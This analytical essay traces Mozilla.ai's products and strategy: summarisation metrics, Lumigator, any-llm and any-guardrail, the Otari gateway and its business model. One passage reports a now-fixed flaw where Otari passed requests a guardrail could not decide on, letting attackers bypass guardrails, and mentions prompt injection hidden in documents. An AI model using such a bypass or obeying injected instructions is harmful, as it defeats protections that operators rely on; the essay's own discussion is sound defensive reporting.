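The simplest version of ROUGE, called ROUGE-1, counts the words that a summary shares with the reference. Precision is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose that the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", which has six words, and two models produce the sentences below.

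| Model's sentence | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat lay on the mat | 6 | 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 10/12, about 0.83 |
| the cat never sat on the mat | 7 | 6 | 6/7 | 6/6 | 12/13, about 0.92 |

The first sentence is nearly right, and the second means the opposite of the reference. The second still scores higher because it contains every reference word and loses only a little precision for adding "never".

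The problem is worse in longer texts. If a model copies a 100-word reference exactly but inserts one "not", it scores more than 0.99 (200/201). An accurate 100-word paraphrase that shares only half of the reference's words scores 0.5.

METEOR and BERTScore penalize paraphrase less. METEOR can match synonyms and different forms of the same word. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into numbers that depend on its context, then matches the most similar words in the two texts, so "lay" gets partial credit for "sat". Neither checks whether a summary is true. In the cat example, six of the seven words in the false sentence still have very close matches in the reference, so its BERTScore may not drop much.

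Lumigator's summarisation scores all come from offline evaluation, which compares a model's answers with a set of right answers. Mozilla.ai's engineers knew that such scores have limits. In their account of the NeurIPS competition, they distinguished offline evaluation from online evaluation, which looks at how people respond to a model in use. They warned that the two don't always agree, so developers need to check whether an offline score is a good guide to what users think.

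The scores are still useful for comparing models. Over hundreds of documents, a model that misses the main points will usually score worse than one that includes them, so a developer can quickly cut twenty candidates to three. Someone then needs to read the remaining models' summaries, particularly when a single wrong word could hurt a patient or cost a client money.

### Was it the right change?

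Money is the best reason for the change. By August 2025 the company had not looked for funding beyond the original $30 million, according to SiliconANGLE. It had little reason to spend that money on training models when Meta and Mistral were giving theirs away. A small team can write a useful tool, and software that works with many models doesn't become obsolete each time someone releases a better model.

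Others were already giving away evaluation software, though. Stanford had HELM, Hugging Face had a leaderboard of open models, and EleutherAI had lm-evaluation-harness, which Mozilla.ai used and contributed to. So Lumigator had to be easier to use, and the engineers' trouble with HELM suggests there was room for improvement. But ease of use is a fairly weak advantage, because a better-funded company can copy it.

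The more serious objection is that the company gave up its safety aim. Instead of a trust layer, it offered developers a tool that only compared how closely different models' summaries matched the references. A model can do well on this and still deceive people, show bias or explain how to make a bomb. Mozilla.ai said that Lumigator would grow into a platform for "ethical and transparent AI development", but the features the company listed in October 2024 did not include tests for any of these problems, so developers would have to add their own.

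In the company's defence, people can't make AI trustworthy without a way to measure what it does. A developer who has learned to test models on real documents is better prepared to test them for bias or false statements later. Mozilla.ai could have made this argument much stronger by including even one basic safety check in the first version, such as whether the original document supports each claim in a summary. This check would also have been a step towards the tool for spotting hallucinations that Surman and Draief described in 2023.

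Critics could also object that Lumigator helps closed models, because it can test OpenAI's models as well as open ones, and the 2024 plan was to reduce people's dependence on closed models. Silber thought many developers chose ChatGPT by default because it was well known and easy to connect to, "even though open source models are more transparent and better in most use cases". A fair comparison would help open models if she was right, and developers would trust the result more if the test included closed models. But for any job where she was wrong, some developers would run the test and choose OpenAI. Mozilla.ai could have prevented that by leaving closed models out, but developers already using ChatGPT would then have had little reason to try Lumigator.

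## What did Mozilla.ai become after Draief?

Draief was still managing director of Mozilla.ai on 15 May 2024, when the Mozilla Foundation announced Syed's appointment. He stopped running Mozilla.ai after that, probably by the end of the year, by which time Silber was interim chief executive.

No known public statement explains why Draief left, and no public evidence ties his departure to the narrowing of the plan. In a Mozilla Foundation post about Syed, Surman said he would spend more of his time supporting the heads of Mozilla.ai and Mozilla Ventures, but he did not indicate that either would soon be replaced.

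### Silber and Dickerson

Under Silber, the company aimed to supply developers with parts for open-source AI systems and build a community around them. She wanted to expand Lumigator to cover fine-tuning, deployment and running models on cloud or local servers. Developers would also get the Blueprints starter code and a hub where they could share what they had learned. For 2025 she planned more partnerships with the academics and research organisations that build open models, because many of their models were strong but few developers used them. She thought developers often lacked "the glue between components".

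The community side grew slowly. *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai*, the company's review of 2025, counts around ten Blueprints by the end of the year, including one that turns documents into a podcast. These are useful examples, but hardly the "rich repository" Silber had hoped for.

John Dickerson took over in mid-March 2025. He had been a tenured professor at the University of Maryland before co-founding ArthurAI, which monitors and improves the performance of AI systems and had raised $55 million. He told SiliconANGLE that his job was to turn Mozilla.ai into a sustainable business with revenue and outside capital, so it would not rely only on the Foundation. He planned to hire salespeople and to raise a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital, in early 2026.

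Dickerson described the early company as mostly a research lab, whereas Surman had called it a start-up on the day it launched and talked about a gap in the market a week later. The accounts are compatible, because Surman was describing what he wanted the company to become and Dickerson was describing how it had spent its first two years. A company with one grant and nothing to sell will work much like a lab, whatever its founders intend. Dickerson also had some reason to stress the contrast, as he had come to change things.

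### Software for switching models

Most of what Mozilla.ai released in 2025 is the glue that Silber described. The company called the collection its Choice-first Stack, which is meant to let developers replace one part of an AI system without rewriting the rest.

The simplest example is any-llm, a Python library. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral use different formats for requests and replies, so a developer who changes provider usually has to change the program too. With any-llm, the developer writes the request once and the library translates it. Its companion, any-agent, does a similar job for agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. It lets developers run the same agent in several ready-made agent-building frameworks and compare the results.

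Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a safety tool that gives developers one interface to different guardrails. A guardrail is a filter, often a small model, that inspects what goes into an LLM or comes out of it. It might look for abusive content, or for instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document to take control of an agent. Guardrail models use different prompts and different labels for what they find, which makes them hard to compare without a common interface. The tool is the closest Mozilla.ai has come to the "trust layer" that Surman and Draief proposed in 2023, but it is only an interface, so the quality of the protection depends on the guardrail a developer chooses.

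The remaining tool, mcpd, manages the outside services that agents use. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard way for AI systems to connect to tools and data, and developers soon published large numbers of MCP servers, the programs that make these connections. Dickerson complained to SiliconANGLE that people choosing from a public registry "have no idea if you can trust them or how secure they are". A developer using mcpd lists the servers and versions an application needs in one file, and the tool starts and manages them. Fixing the versions prevents surprises when a server changes, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing an unsafe server. SiliconANGLE described mcpd as a curated registry, which would help more with trust, but Mozilla.ai's review of the year presents it only as a management tool.

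### One request through Otari

In 2026, Mozilla.ai launched Otari, which combines several of these pieces in a gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the model providers. It seems to have grown out of any-llm-gateway, one of the 2025 releases. The project's README, *mozilla-ai/otari*, and the first launch post, *Otari*, explain most of how it works.

Suppose an insurer has a program that summarises customers' complaints. Without a gateway, the program holds the insurer's OpenAI key and sends each complaint straight to OpenAI, and the insurer may not find out what this costs until the bill comes. With Otari, a request goes roughly like this:

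1. The program sends the complaint to Otari in the format that OpenAI's service uses, and names the model it wants. To set this up, the developer has changed little more than an address and a key.
2. Otari looks up the key. It is a virtual key, which belongs to one user and works only at the gateway, while Otari keeps the insurer's real credentials for each provider. If a virtual key leaks, the insurer can cancel it without disturbing anyone else.
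3. Otari checks the user's spending against a budget and the number of requests against a limit per minute. It stops the request if the user has reached either one.
4. If the insurer has turned on guardrails, Otari runs them and can block the request.
5. Otari passes the complaint to the provider. If that provider is down, it can try another one.
6. The model may ask for a web search or want to run some code. Otari does this itself, keeping the code in an isolated container, and returns the result to the model. This can happen several times.
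7. Otari sends the summary back to the program and records the cost, any errors and the number of tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for.

The insurer therefore controls who can use a model, how much they can spend and where the data goes. It could also move the whole job from a closed model to an open-weight one by changing the model's name. The sixth step matters most for open models, because closed providers usually supply search and code execution with their services, while a downloaded model comes with neither.

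*The Control Layer* (Dickerson, July 2026) gave the company's reasons for building this. Organisations were using dozens of models at once, each with its own prices and limits. A feature that cost $200 a month in testing could cost $20,000 a month once customers used it. Regulated industries needed to know "which model said what, when, to whom, and why".

His point about cost is the strongest, since a gateway that handles every request can keep a running total of the bill. He promises more on regulation than a gateway can do. Otari can record which model was used, when and for whom, but the insurer has to store the reply as well to know what it was, and a log can't show *why* an LLM produced it. Nothing in the seven steps establishes that the summary is correct.

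Some of the controls also had gaps until recently. The company's second launch post, *Introducing Otari*, advertised "automatic budget enforcement", but a single request could still exceed its spending limit. When an agent used tools several times in one request, Otari counted only the last step. The most serious flaw was that Otari let a request through if a guardrail couldn't reach a decision. An attacker could have bypassed the guardrail by finding inputs that kept it from reaching one.

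People outside the company helped to fix all of these faults, according to Rein (2026) in *What Devs Wilding Hackathon taught us about Otari*. The online event ran from 28 October to 11 November 2026; 252 people registered, and 98 submitted projects. It also produced 165 issues (bug reports and requests for changes), and participants wrote many of the fixes themselves. Draief had described this kind of outside help to the Lords, although Otari is source code rather than model weights.

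### Did the business come about?

In August 2025 Dickerson told SiliconANGLE that the company's first commercial product would come out in October. It was for office workers who are comfortable with technology but don't write code, and who want to automate repetitive tasks. Mozilla.ai would build it from its open-source components, keep the product closed and sell access to it online.

Mozilla.ai released an early test version that October called the Agent Platform, with a waiting list for the next version due to open in January 2026. Octonous appears to be the same product under a new name. A user connects tools such as email or a calendar, describes a task in plain language and approves each action before the agent carries it out. Mozilla.ai's own staff use it to turn feedback from the chat service Slack into entries on GitHub, where they keep their code, according to a notice beside *How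 to plug an open-weight model into your coding agent*. The company lists no public code for Octonous, so it seems to have kept to its plan for a closed product. It also planned to sell the product, but Octonous was still free in May 2026.

| Product | Open source? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any-llm, any-guardrail, mcpd | Yes | On the company's home page |
| any-agent, Lumigator | Yes | Missing from the home page |
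| Otari, run by the customer | Yes, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Free |
| Otari.ai, run by Mozilla.ai | A paid service around the open gateway | On sale at early-access prices |
| Octonous | No public code listed | On the home page |

Mozilla.ai's home page from November 2026, *We're building a future where AI works for you*, doesn't mention Lumigator, even though Silber had expected two years earlier that it would become the centre of the company's work. Mozilla.ai may still maintain Lumigator, but no longer promotes it there.

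Otari is Mozilla.ai's clearest attempt to earn money. According to the product page, *Otari by Mozilla AI*, as of December 2026 customers of the hosted service pay a 4.5 per cent fee when they add money to their account, and then pay the providers' list prices for tokens. Those who bring their own provider keys pay no fee. The company also sells subscriptions to open-weight models for programmers, and offers deployment and support to larger customers.

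The fee alone won't pay for many employees. It brings in $45 on a top-up of $1,000. If engineers cost $300,000 a year each, paying for ten would take about $67 million in annual top-ups. Open-weight models make this harder because they are so cheap. In an example from *Use the Otari Gateway with OpenCode*, two sessions with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 used 8,621 tokens and cost one cent, so Mozilla.ai's share would have been about a twentieth of a cent. Mozilla.ai also earns more from the fee when customers spend more, though it promotes Otari as a way to spend less. Subscriptions avoid this conflict because a customer paying a fixed price is more profitable when using a cheaper model.

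Mozilla.ai has published no revenue figures, and no Series A is known. In August 2026 the funding database VCBacked still listed only the Foundation's original $30 million. Such databases do miss rounds, but a company would normally announce a large one.

It is also unclear who runs Mozilla.ai now. AI Engineer's directory lists Dickerson as chief executive, and he was writing about strategy on the company's blog in July 2026. But in December, Mozilla's leadership page for the company listed a chief of staff, Sally Coome, and a vice president of engineering, Alejandro Gonzalez, but no chief executive, and it did not mention Dickerson. There is no known public announcement of his departure.

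The same page lists a two-person board of Surman and Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian. At the launch, two of the three directors came from outside Mozilla. The company is now formally less independent than it was under Draief, though it may be as free as ever in its daily work.

### "Owners, not renters"

This closeness fits Mozilla's wider strategy, which it promoted as "Rewiring Mozilla" in 2025 and "Owners, not renters" in 2026. The leadership page now describes Mozilla.ai's purpose as building "tools you can own, not rent". Krikorian made the argument at a conference run by the technology publisher O'Reilly. O'Reilly Media's *Owners, Not Renters* (2026) is a write-up of the conversation, drafted by Claude, Anthropic's closed model.

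eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy* reports that Mozilla wanted its investments to make open-source AI "easier than closed" for developers, which implies that closed AI is currently easier. Mozilla.ai said so more directly in its first Otari post, where it admitted that choosing a closed provider for a new project "feels like a no-brainer". The provider supplies search, code execution and spending controls, and a developer who switches to an open-weight model loses most of them.

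Silber's answer to ChatGPT's convenience had been to help developers find a better model. Otari is based on the more convincing idea that developers might know an open model is good enough and still avoid it because of everything they would have to build around it.

Mozilla's first report on the state of open-source AI, published in July 2026, came to much the same conclusion. According to the summary in *What tech leaders should take from Mozilla's inaugural open source AI report* (Hogg, 2026), the report argues that open-source AI is ready, that the pricing of closed AI is breaking down, and that the real fight is over the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. The conclusion is plausible, and recent progress in open-weight models supports the claim that open-source AI is ready. But Mozilla had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because Mozilla.ai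 was selling a harness that same month.

Dickerson argued that since good models were becoming interchangeable, companies would compete on how reliably and cheaply they used them, and that "control is the new moat". He meant an advantage for the companies that use AI. Mozilla.ai's own advantage is much harder to see. Otari lets customers change providers without rewriting their applications, but they can replace Otari almost as easily because it accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Surman told CNBC that the alternative to the large companies would be "a lot of small pieces", and acknowledged that Mozilla couldn't match their spending.

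The slogan also covers very different arrangements. An insurer that runs Otari on its own machines with a downloaded model owns nearly everything it needs. If it runs Otari itself but sends the complaints to OpenAI, it owns the gateway and rents the model. If it uses Otari.ai to reach OpenAI, it rents both, and Mozilla.ai collects a fee for connecting it to a closed model.

### Is a partly closed product a betrayal?

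At the 2023 launch, Mozilla promised an open alternative to the large technology companies. Two years later its chief executive was planning a closed product, which could disappoint someone who had believed that promise.

Mozilla.ai replies in the first Otari post that Otari is "open core" and Otari.ai is "a transparent business layer on top". Open core usually means that a company gives away the central software and charges for additions. Customers can pay Mozilla.ai to run the gateway for convenience, or they can run it themselves for privacy, which keeps their prompts and the models' replies from ever reaching the company. They can switch between the two without rewriting their applications.

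This is a good reply for Otari because the gateway is open source, so customers could keep using it if Mozilla.ai raised its prices or closed down. Few closed providers offer anything comparable. At launch, however, the company offered several features that large organisations need only in the hosted service, including team roles and rules for routing requests between providers. An organisation that ran the gateway itself had to do without them or write its own. The promise about prompts also applies only to customers who host Otari themselves, so those who pay for the convenience of the hosted service give up some privacy.

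The company, whose full name is MZL.AI, PBC, has some further protection because it is a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' financial interests. That duty would matter more if outside investors bought in, because they would expect a return that the Foundation has never needed.

The reply works less well for Octonous, because its open components do not let a customer inspect the finished product or keep it running if Mozilla.ai stops. The approval step does give users a real say over what the agent does, which is the kind of agency Mozilla asked for in 2020. But they have to take Mozilla.ai's word that the agent does only what it shows them, as they would with any other company's closed product.
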